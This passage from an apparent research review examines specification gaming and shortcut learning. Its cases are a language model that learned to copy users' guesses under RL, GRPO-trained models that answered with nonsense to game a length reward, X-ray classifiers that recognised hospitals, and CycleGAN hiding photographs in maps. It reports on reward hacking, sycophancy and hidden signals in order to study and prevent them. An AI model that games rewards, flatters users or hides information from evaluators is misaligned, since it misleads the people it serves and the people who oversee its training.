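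The difference between the conditions fits the reward that copying earned in each. Choosing at random among four options earns 0.25 on average, so copying beats guessing only if the user is right more than a quarter of the time. Working out the sum would have earned 1 in every condition. Copying therefore scored above guessing but below the intended solution, and with a longer run or a model better at arithmetic, calculation might have replaced copying.

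This was reinforcement learning, but the failure looks much like shortcut learning. The designers wanted right answers and the reward was for right answers. The failure came from prompts in which the user's guess tended to agree with the right answer, much as position agreed with shape in the stars and moons example. "Hitchhiking" is a slightly odd name for this, because copying a right guess earned the model its reward, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame.

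### Features inside a model

A trait can also be something inside the network. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on arithmetic word problems for 20 updates and tracked its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Before training, they picked 15 of the 32,768 features in one middle layer: the five that correlated most strongly with right answers, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong answers, and five controls with almost no correlation. They then trained only the later layers, so any given text always produced the same activity in the layer they were tracking, which kept the transmission term at zero.

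Features associated with right answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while the share of right answers in training kept rising, from 16% early on to 63% at the end. Across individual updates, the predicted and measured changes in the ten non-control features had a correlation of 0.98.

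When Soubki and colleagues trained every layer, the two terms sometimes had opposite signs. One feature associated with correct answers became less active over the first three updates in all three runs. Responses that activated it had become more common, which raised its average by about 0.10. But the model had also changed how it represented the same text, which lowered the average by about 0.15. Comparing only the averages before and after those updates would have suggested that training selected against the feature.

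### What the close fit tests

The Price equation is true by definition, so a correlation of 0.98 is not strong support for a theory. Soubki and colleagues' estimate uses only the probabilities of responses before and after each update, without any rewards, so it would have fitted just as well if the rewards had been random. The close fit does confirm that about 500 sampled responses are enough to estimate the terms in models of this size, which is useful for monitoring. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that it does not forecast training, since the calculation needs the updated model.

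Their sycophancy test shows that relative fitness can differ greatly from reward. The user's guess was wrong on all 512 test questions, so copying it would have earned no reward. Selection for copying was still strongly positive, because the models had learned to copy on the training questions and generalized this to the test questions. The selection term includes every change in the probability of a response, whatever caused it. The equation could separate a good score from an abundance of genomes with the robots, but with a language model's responses, the selection term includes both the effect of the reward and the network's own inductive bias.

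A feature's correlation with reward before training usually matched the direction in which the feature later moved. This is the finding that could have come out otherwise. There were exceptions. In one run that trained every layer, selection lowered a control feature by 0.14 over the first three updates, more than it raised some of the features associated with right answers. In another such run, it lowered the same feature by only 0.01.

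Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows the unwanted trait. They did not test this remedy, and to use it, someone must first identify the trait and find a way to measure it.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait spread. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it on different models and training pipelines. More varied training may be one such pressure. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that it makes a model more likely to reason explicitly about how to get reward, a strategy that can work in many environments.

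The earlier numbers show why this could happen. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, spread evenly over 100 environments, and each environment has its own trick, as rare and as highly rewarded as the exploit above. Each trick grows for only 10 steps but needs 12 to become the majority. A general strategy, with the same advantage in every environment, grows for all 1,000 steps if what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. With a single environment, the trick and the general strategy would both grow for 1,000 steps, so the general strategy would have no edge.

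*Physics of RL* analyzes a more detailed toy model, in which an AI can do each task either by reasoning about reward or by using an ordinary skill for that task. Both methods can reach perfect performance, each improves faster the more the AI uses it, and improvement in one environment partly transfers to others. In a single environment, the AI ends up reasoning about reward if that method starts out more effective or improves much faster. Adding environments has the same effect as speeding up learning. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the ordinary skills, then with enough environments the AI ends up using it even if it was very rare at the start, though the rarer it was, the more environments this takes.

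The post's author warns against taking the details seriously. The model assumes, for instance, that getting better at a task by one route never helps with the other. It also gives no reason to expect variety to favour bad strategies in particular. One reader commented that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and arithmetic is not reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

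### Force, metric and bias

The most ambitious attempt to unify these methods is by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. It covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the algorithms that train neural networks, all in one line:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

θ is a list of parameters, or of average traits in a population. The force f is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M rescales the step, making it longer in some directions than others. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the force, such as momentum left over from earlier steps. The term ξ is random noise.

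Frank gets the first term from the Price equation by fitting a straight line to fitness as a function of the trait. If the line has slope f, the selection term equals f times the variance of the trait. With several traits, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, which is M. The transmission term becomes b. If the population shrinks until all its members are nearly identical, the slope becomes an ordinary gradient and the variance vanishes, so M has to come from somewhere else. Plain gradient descent uses an M that treats all directions alike. Newton's method takes M from the curvature of the function it is optimizing. Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, roughly estimates M from recent steps and adds momentum.

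This notation makes it easy to see where methods differ. The ordinary and natural policy gradients have the same force, the slope of expected reward, and differ only in the metric. The example above took 12 steps with one metric and 137 with the other.

But M stands for different things in different methods. In a population, M is the existing variation, and a population without variation in some direction cannot move that way, however steep the slope. In gradient descent, the programmer chooses M, and any parameter with a nonzero slope can move. Frank calls the law a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. In 2018 he had described his broader claims of universal structure, which extend to thermodynamics, as conjectures.

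### Correlations that the equation does not supply

The Price equation would also describe how a storm changes the average size of pebbles on a beach. Since no case of specification gaming could contradict the equation, no case can confirm it as an explanation. It describes all the failures with the same mathematics, but this does not show that they share a cause.

It becomes informative once someone supplies the correlations. The proxy and the true objective can both serve as traits. If types grow in proportion to their proxy score P, and offspring are copies of their parents, the average true value J changes by

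ΔJ̄ = Cov(P, J)/P̄.

The average true value rises as long as it correlates positively with the proxy in the current population, and selection can change that correlation. Suppose half the population fails and scores 0 on both the proxy and true value, 49% is honest and scores 0.6 on both, and 1% is an exploit with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0. Under the exponential rule, the average true value rises from 0.29 to 0.50 in four steps as the honest strategy displaces the failures. It then falls to 0.17 by the twelfth step as the exploit displaces the honest strategy, while the average proxy score rises throughout.

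This example assumes the exploit's existence, score and starting share, none of which the equation provides. Robots get new behaviours by mutation, while a language model starts from the responses that its earlier training made likely. Two systems could therefore follow the same growth rule on the same score, and one might contain an exploit that the other never produces.

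## Training for short answers with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) compared evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the sycophancy experiment. Both methods started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and used the same reward to train it to give shorter answers. In some of the GRPO runs, the model learned to answer with short strings of nonsense, but this didn't happen in any of the ES runs.

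### A reward that only counts characters

For each question, Qiu and colleagues wrote down the shortest correct answer, a. A response y then earned

R = −|length(y) − length(a)|,

measured in characters, so the best possible reward was 0. The training set had just two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the reference answer. The other asked whether penguins can fly, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Its reference answer was "No", although the premises imply "Yes".

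The reward does not depend on whether a response is right. For the sum, the intended answer "8" and the exploit "#" both earn 0, while a correct explanation 200 characters long earns −199. A model that starts out wordy can therefore raise its reward just as much by learning to write short nonsense as by learning to answer briefly.

### Two ways to turn rewards into an update

At each iteration, both methods make 30 attempts at each question. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) set out the two update rules side by side in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*.

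GRPO samples 30 responses from one model, which picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. Response i gets an advantage Aᵢ, which is its reward after GRPO's usual standardization within the group. GRPO then moves the parameters θ roughly in the direction

(1/30) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where π(yᵢ) is the model's probability of giving response yᵢ, and ∇ stands for the gradient. Because log π(yᵢ) is a sum over tokens, this step pushes up the probability of every token in an above-average response and pushes down the probability of every token in a below-average one. GRPO also limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Many versions subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model.

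ES makes 30 copies of the model and adds random noise to every parameter. Copy n has parameters θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of seven billion random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy answers by always choosing its most probable token, so its response involves no further chance. ES standardizes the 30 rewards as GRPO does, which gives each copy a score Zₙ, and changes the original model by

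θ ← θ + α(1/30) Σ Zₙεₙ.

In this experiment, the step size α was half of σ. ES needs only the copies' rewards and never computes a gradient through the model.

Suppose that one attempt out of 30 produces short nonsense and the other 29 all earn the same lower reward. Both methods assign the nonsense a standardized reward of about 5.4. GRPO then makes the tokens in that nonsense more probable. ES moves the model about 9% of the way toward the copy that wrote the nonsense, and the other copies add a smaller random shift. The updated model may or may not write nonsense.

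### Nonsense under a weak penalty or none

Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 1,000 iterations. They tested the models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 20 responses to each. They rescaled the reward so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters. Their table gives means and standard deviations across runs for the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

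| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

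ES had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and one of its settings earned the highest average reward in the table. A failure to raise the reward therefore does not explain why ES avoided nonsense.

Qiu and colleagues left the models that hacked out of the averages, and the table does not show how many there were. This exclusion may be why GRPO without a penalty seems to have stayed closer to the original model than GRPO with one. Qiu and colleagues also write that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES, but this figure compares the most variable GRPO setting with the steadiest ES setting. The ratio is about 5 between the steadiest GRPO setting and the more variable ES setting.

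The ES model could also have scored higher. Its average reward of 0.919 means it missed the target length by about 162 characters on average. Scores near 1 were the most common, so some much longer responses must have pulled the average down. A model that answered all eight test questions with a single meaningless symbol would miss by fewer than two characters on average and score 0.999. Longer training with ES might still have led to this exploit.

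The February 2026 version of the paper has more reinforcement learning baselines for other tasks but the same results for short answers. The abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still lists reduced susceptibility to reward hacking as an advantage of ES.

### Noise in every token, or a neighbourhood of good solutions

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it more chances to sample a token that exploits the reward. If the model opens its response with a stray symbol 1% of the time, the symbol will appear in about 26% of groups of 30 responses, and GRPO can then reinforce it. An ES copy will produce the symbol only if the noise in its parameters makes it the most probable choice. This explanation is less convincing for symbols later in a response, since nonsense in the middle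 of a long response doesn't make it shorter.

The other explanation is that ES optimizes a whole neighbourhood of models. On average, its update raises

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

which is the expected score F of a noisy copy and not the score of the model itself. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, call this the Gaussian-smoothed objective. An exploit that breaks when the parameters change slightly has a low average around it, even if its own score is high.

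For example, suppose an exploit scores 1 and an honest solution scores 0.9. The exploit's score drops to 0 if any of its critical parameters moves by more than 2σ, while the noise doesn't affect the honest solution's score. Each critical parameter stays within 2σ about 95% of the time. With one critical parameter, the exploit averages about 0.95, which is still higher than the honest solution's 0.9. With three, it averages about 0.87, which is lower.

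This only helps if exploits are fragile, which commenters on the forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* doubted. One pointed out that with very small noise, ES estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning. Larger noise does favour broad regions of good solutions, but the commenter saw no general reason why a hack should be more brittle than an intended solution. The short-answer reward partly supports this doubt, because a hacked model gets the same reward if noise makes it write "%" instead of "#", whereas a model that has to write "Paris" has fewer ways to be right.

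The same commenter suggested measuring the reward around hacked solutions, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could take a model that learned to write nonsense under GRPO and a model that gives short, correct answers, add ES-sized noise to both, and compare how far their rewards fall. They could then continue training the hacked model with ES. If exploits are fragile, the hacked model should lose more reward under noise, and ES should move it away from the nonsense. If the hacked model keeps its reward under noise and still writes nonsense as ES training continues, then ES can keep the exploit but rarely finds it, which would favour the explanation based on token noise.

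*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence for fragile exploits. In one experiment, a larger model judged a small model as it trained on school mathematics. As the small model began to fool the judge, the gradient of the reward grew much steeper and the true reward collapsed. Penalizing steep gradients, which steers training toward flatter regions, prevented this. The training still sampled every token at random, so token noise alone did not cause the hacking. But Ackermann and colleagues say they have not shown that their method avoids regions that are flat and wrong. A reward for length alone may well have such regions.

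### What later comparisons found

Later comparisons of ES and GRPO mostly concern accuracy, forgetting and the variety of solutions, so they test Qiu and colleagues' claim about hacking only indirectly. Several are relevant to the broader view of ES as a gentle method, which includes Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that ES is less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With ES, the model neared its best Countdown performance after about 200 iterations, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test, kept falling with further training and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

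Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn with ES and with GRPO, using no KL penalty for either. After the first task, Countdown, ES had changed the model's outputs on that task slightly less than GRPO, in line with the short-answer results. But training on mathematics changed the model's outputs on chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 with ES, compared with 0.01 with GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

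Hoy and colleagues trace these side effects to random drift. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the task, and in those directions ES simply adds up noise. For a model with d parameters, the squared distance it travels in T iterations is then about

α²dT/N,

where N is the number of copies. With their settings for the first task (α = 0.00075, N = 30, T = 100 and d of about 4 billion), this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. A model can therefore move a long way in its parameters without much optimization pressure behind the movement.

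However, when Hoy and colleagues averaged the parameters of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply, so the two models are not separated by a region of bad ones. Accuracy rose quickly along the direction from the original model to the GRPO model, then fell again soon beyond that model. Along the direction to the ES model, accuracy rose more gradually, over a much greater distance. This fits with ES finding broader solutions, but it doesn't show that exploits are narrower than honest solutions.

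Ba and colleagues dispute that large parameter changes must cause forgetting. They found that models largely kept their other abilities under ES with suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues each used 200 examples per task. The short-answer experiment used only two examples, so overfitting may partly explain its results too.

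Ba and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was right. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the original model in 15 of 18 comparisons, both with 16 samples and with 32, while ES models did better than it on average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also found that ES preserved a wider range of solutions. GRPO's tendency to concentrate on responses that have already scored well could also help it settle on an exploit, but in these experiments it was concentrating on correct answers.

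The GRPO baseline may also be weak. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues report 16.8% accuracy for ES and at most 14.9% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 15.2% for ES and 37.6% for GRPO. The evaluations differ somewhat, but the ES results nearly agree, so much of the gap between the GRPO results probably comes from how each team implemented and tuned GRPO. Those choices could also affect whether GRPO hacks a reward.

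*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different methods find loopholes in simulated versions of real regulations. Reinforcement learning rediscovered more of the known loopholes than an evolutionary search with the same number of attempts. But that search evolved text, not the model's parameters, so the result is little evidence about evolution strategies.

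Eight ES runs in the short-answer table produced no nonsense, but that is too few runs to rule out occasional hacking. If ES hacked in a quarter of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no hacking in eight. ES can also hack in other settings, since an evolution strategy found the endless loop in *Q\*bert*. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the original model cannot be used to rank methods by their vulnerability, because the behaviour each method favours also depends on where the flaw in the score lies. ES might easily exploit a flaw that is spread over a broad region of parameters.

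One task and one model therefore cannot establish that ES is safer than reinforcement learning, but they are a counterexample to the idea that every optimizer exploits a faulty score equally. None of the repairs to the simulated robots replaced the optimizer, whereas here a different optimizer did not produce the nonsense even though the reward was still faulty.

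## An X-ray classifier and an image translator

The language models that learned to answer in nonsense were trained to increase a reward, but neural networks trained without one can also fail in ways that look like gaming. Two examples are a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and another trained to turn aerial photographs into maps.

### A pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals

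Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing.

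The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen sick case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital each film came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. But the token was not essential. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them, on average.

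The hospital helped predict the pneumonia label because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films had it, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's films came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labelling also differed, because the software used for Mount Sinai's films counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The difference in rates therefore came partly from real illness and partly from the labelling.

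### How much the hospital alone is worth

Suppose that two hospitals supply 1,000 films each, and that 30% of the films from hospital A and 1% of those from hospital B show pneumonia. A rule gives every film from A the same high score and every film from B the same low score. Of the 310 sick patients, 300 are at A, and of the 1,690 healthy ones, 990 are at B. For a random sick patient and a random healthy one, there are three possibilities:

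- The sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, with probability (300/310) × (990/1,690) = 0.567. The rule ranks them correctly.
- Both are at the same hospital, with probability 0.420. The rule scores them equally.
- The sick patient is at B and the healthy one at A, with probability 0.013. The rule ranks them wrongly.

The AUC is 0.567 + 0.420/2, or about 0.78, although the rule ignores the lungs completely.

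The rule's score reflects a real difference between the hospitals, since a film from A is 30 times as likely to show pneumonia as one from B. The rule also lowers the loss that such networks are trained to minimize. Predicting 15.5% for every film gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.431, while predicting 30% for A and 1% for B gives 0.333. A network that can detect pneumonia from the lungs can still lower its loss by also using the hospital, unless the lungs alone are enough to decide every case. But at a third hospital the rule would give every film the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5. If A and B exchanged their rates of pneumonia, the rule's AUC would be 0.22.

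Zech and colleagues tried the same rule on their pooled test films from NIH and Mount Sinai, and it scored 0.861. A network trained only on Mount Sinai films, where telling the two hospitals apart could not lower the loss, scored 0.862 on the pooled test films. The network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931.

Pooling the data had not made the network better at reading films within either hospital. On Mount Sinai films it scored 0.805, against 0.802 for the network trained only there. On NIH films it scored 0.733, against 0.750 for the network trained only at NIH. The gain came from comparisons between hospitals. In roughly 73% of the possible sick-healthy pairs in the pooled test, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. A network that matched the pooled network's scores within each hospital, but always ranked Mount Sinai patients as more likely to be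 sick than NIH patients, would score about 0.93 on the pooled test. Using the hospital to predict disease therefore scored higher than the intended solution on data like the training data.

The jointly trained network still did best of the three in Indiana, where the others scored 0.756 and 0.725. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these differences could be due to chance. But they leave open the possibility that pooling didn't make the network worse, and mainly made its score at the training hospitals misleading.

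### Changing only where the sick patients came from

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those patients between the hospitals varied. The network design and the loss stayed the same. The table gives the AUC in each condition and the AUC from predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, on data with the same split.

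| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared. This strongly supports the data-artifact explanation, because the researchers created and removed the correlation by choosing which patients to include. The improvement at the training hospitals is clearer than the decline in Indiana, where each figure is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

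The problem remains even when a network is trained and used at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their films apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 films from separate sources

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case, in which COVID-19 detectors are trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Several teams had already trained detectors this way. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, combining 408 positive X-rays, which a public repository had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with negative X-rays from NIH.

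In such a dataset, a network can reach an AUC of 1 just by recognizing the source of each film. A network that looked only for signs of disease could at best match that score, and would score lower if some infected patients had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from other hospitals, and simpler models had the same problem.

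The researchers also edited films to find out what the networks were using. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative film by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This result is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy, which could have other causes.

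Testing at new hospitals does not expose every shortcut. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative films in a second dataset too, so a network that relied on positioning could do fairly well there. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, cause a similar problem. A network that relies on drains might score well at every hospital but miss the patients who have not yet been treated.

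In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said that the COVID-19 models were probably rarely or never used clinically.

### Whether newer models still do this

Medical imaging models still often fail on films from new places. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the others. Networks trained on PadChest, from Spain, had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on new PadChest films but 0.53 to 0.65 on films from Stanford. Results were better for other pairs of collections, but no design was consistently robust. A separate classifier almost perfectly identified which collection a film came from.

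These results do not prove that the diagnostic networks relied on the source. The collections also differ in their patients and labels, and two radiologists who reviewed a sample disagreed with many of the labels. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model's internal features can reveal the hospital even if the model doesn't use that information for diagnosis. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that a simple classifier can identify where a brain scan was taken even from the features of untrained networks.

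Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts in a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. Classifiers built on its features detected collapsed lungs slightly better in films with drains (an AUC of 0.840) than in films without them (0.812). The pattern of confidence across the model's layers was also consistent with a drain shortcut. But when the researchers inspected five films for unreliable drain labels, three contained a drain despite being labelled "no drain", so this evidence is suggestive at best. Zech and colleagues varied the correlation itself, but none of these newer studies did.

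### Photographs hidden in maps

DeGrave and colleagues also used a CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, to turn COVID-negative films into positive-looking ones. It changed the lungs but also the markers and the edges of the picture, which pointed to shortcuts in the data. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, discovered a now well-known failure of CycleGAN itself while translating between aerial photographs and maps.

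CycleGAN needs examples of both kinds of image but no matching pairs. Chu and colleagues used about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Training lowers the average of

L = A(F) + A(G) + ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

The terms A(F) and A(G) penalize unrealistic images. To compute them, two more networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, while F and G learn to produce images that these networks classify as real. These terms alone would allow F to draw a realistic map of the wrong place. The last two terms, called the cycle-consistency loss, measure how much an image changes when it is translated and then translated back. They are meant to make the map match the photograph, since G has to reconstruct the photograph from the map alone.

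Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs were more accurate than the generated maps should have allowed. In one original photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but G reproduced every dot. When the researchers increased the contrast of the map, they found fine variations in areas that had looked blank.

They then added noise to generated maps before G translated them back. Noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Noise that varied gradually across the image had little effect. Compressing the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible streets and buildings.

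Hiding the details reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose roofs are black (0) or white (1) equally often, and a proper map draws both as the same grey. Whatever shade G outputs, its average error per roof pixel is at least 0.5. If F makes the grey one level lighter for white roofs, G can reconstruct every roof perfectly. The change is only 1/256 of the brightness range, so it need not make the map look less realistic.

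Chu and colleagues point out that a perfect one-to-one translation is impossible, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. An ordinary map therefore doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph perfectly. The loss rewards perfect reconstruction but doesn't require the information to be visible, so a map with a hidden signal scores better than an ordinary one, however many photographs are available.

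This resembles the boat circling in *Coast Runners* more than the pneumonia detector. Dharna and colleagues describe models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to hacking their objectives. CycleGAN has no reward, but like those models it produces some of its own inputs, which an ordinary classifier does not. F makes the maps that G receives, and training adjusts both networks together, so F can add any signal G can read. Chu and colleagues found that the signal needed to make G produce a chosen photograph became fainter as training continued, so G was becoming more sensitive to such signals.

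### Is the training data a proxy?

Both failures fit one definition if the training distribution counts as part of the proxy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a dataset as a sample from a distorted view of the world. On this account, training optimized the pneumonia detector for performance in a distorted world, while its designers cared about performance in the real one. A good argument for this view is that Krakovna and colleagues already count a simulator as part of the specification, and a designer chooses a dataset much as a designer chooses a simulator.

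The pneumonia example then fits the formal definition of hacking by Skalse and colleagues. A classifier that reads lungs might have an AUC of 0.70 at every hospital. The hospital rule scores higher than that on the pooled films from hospitals A and B (0.78) but lower at a third hospital (0.50). Switching from the classifier to the rule therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. CycleGAN also fits, if the true objective includes keeping the information visible.

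However, this definition hides where the error comes from. Let D be the distribution of the training data and D\* the distribution of the cases that matter. Let ℓ be the loss used in training and ℓ\* a loss that captures everything the designers want. The gap between the loss they care about and the loss they measure is

E_D\*[ℓ\*] − E_D[ℓ] = (E_D\*[ℓ\*] − E_D[ℓ\*]) + (E_D[ℓ\*] − E_D[ℓ]).

The first bracket is the error from using the wrong cases, and the second is the error from using the wrong loss. The pneumonia detector's error came mostly from the wrong cases, though inaccurate labels also contributed some error of the second kind. CycleGAN's error came from the wrong loss. Unlimited data from D would remove neither error, and unlimited data from D\* would remove only the first.

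The broad definition also makes it too easy to call something gaming. If a new scanner produces films too blurred for anyone to read, a classifier will do worse on them, but it has not exploited anything. Whether the hospital shortcut is a fault depends on where people use the classifier. Hospitals A and B could estimate risk better by taking their own pneumonia rates into account, as long as those rates stayed the same. The same network could thus be gaming its specification for one user and not for another. It is still reasonable to call the training data a "proxy", but doing so does not show that the failures share a cause.

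### New data or a changed loss

For the pneumonia detector, balancing the data removed the gap without changing the loss. Collecting data more carefully may also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

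Adding training data can make a classifier worse. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added abnormal cases from two outside collections to data from a breast-screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. All the normal cases still came from the programme, so every outside film was abnormal. On a fixed set of films from the programme, the AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 or 0.640 with one outside collection, depending on which was added, and to 0.620 with both. A classifier using the same features could identify the source with an AUC of 0.9998. The network may have learned to recognize the source, but the added cases were also easier to see than typical screening cases, which could explain part of the decline.

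Researchers have also tried to solve the data problem by changing the loss, for example by adding a penalty when the network's features reveal the hospital. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that this reduced the information about the hospital but did not reliably improve diagnosis elsewhere. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a better result for tissue images, where a similar method cut the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579 while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. These methods need both sick and healthy patients from the same source. DeGrave and colleagues note that the methods cannot work under worst-case confounding, because removing all information about the source would also remove all information about the disease label.

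Fixing CycleGAN requires changing what training measures. Chu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, modifying the cycle-consistency loss or giving each map an extra channel for details that do not belong in the visible picture. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) tested a related remedy on microscope images of cell nuclei. It added a filter that removes fine-grained signals from the generated images during training, so the networks could no longer use them for reconstruction. Another network trained on the resulting images was then better at outlining nuclei.

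Different data could help CycleGAN only by changing the task. If the two kinds of image contained equal amounts of information, CycleGAN might be able to reconstruct the originals perfectly without hiding anything. If the designers had matching pairs of photographs and maps, they could compare each generated map with the correct one, but that would require a new loss as well as new data.

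## Shortcuts learned when the correct feature predicts perfectly

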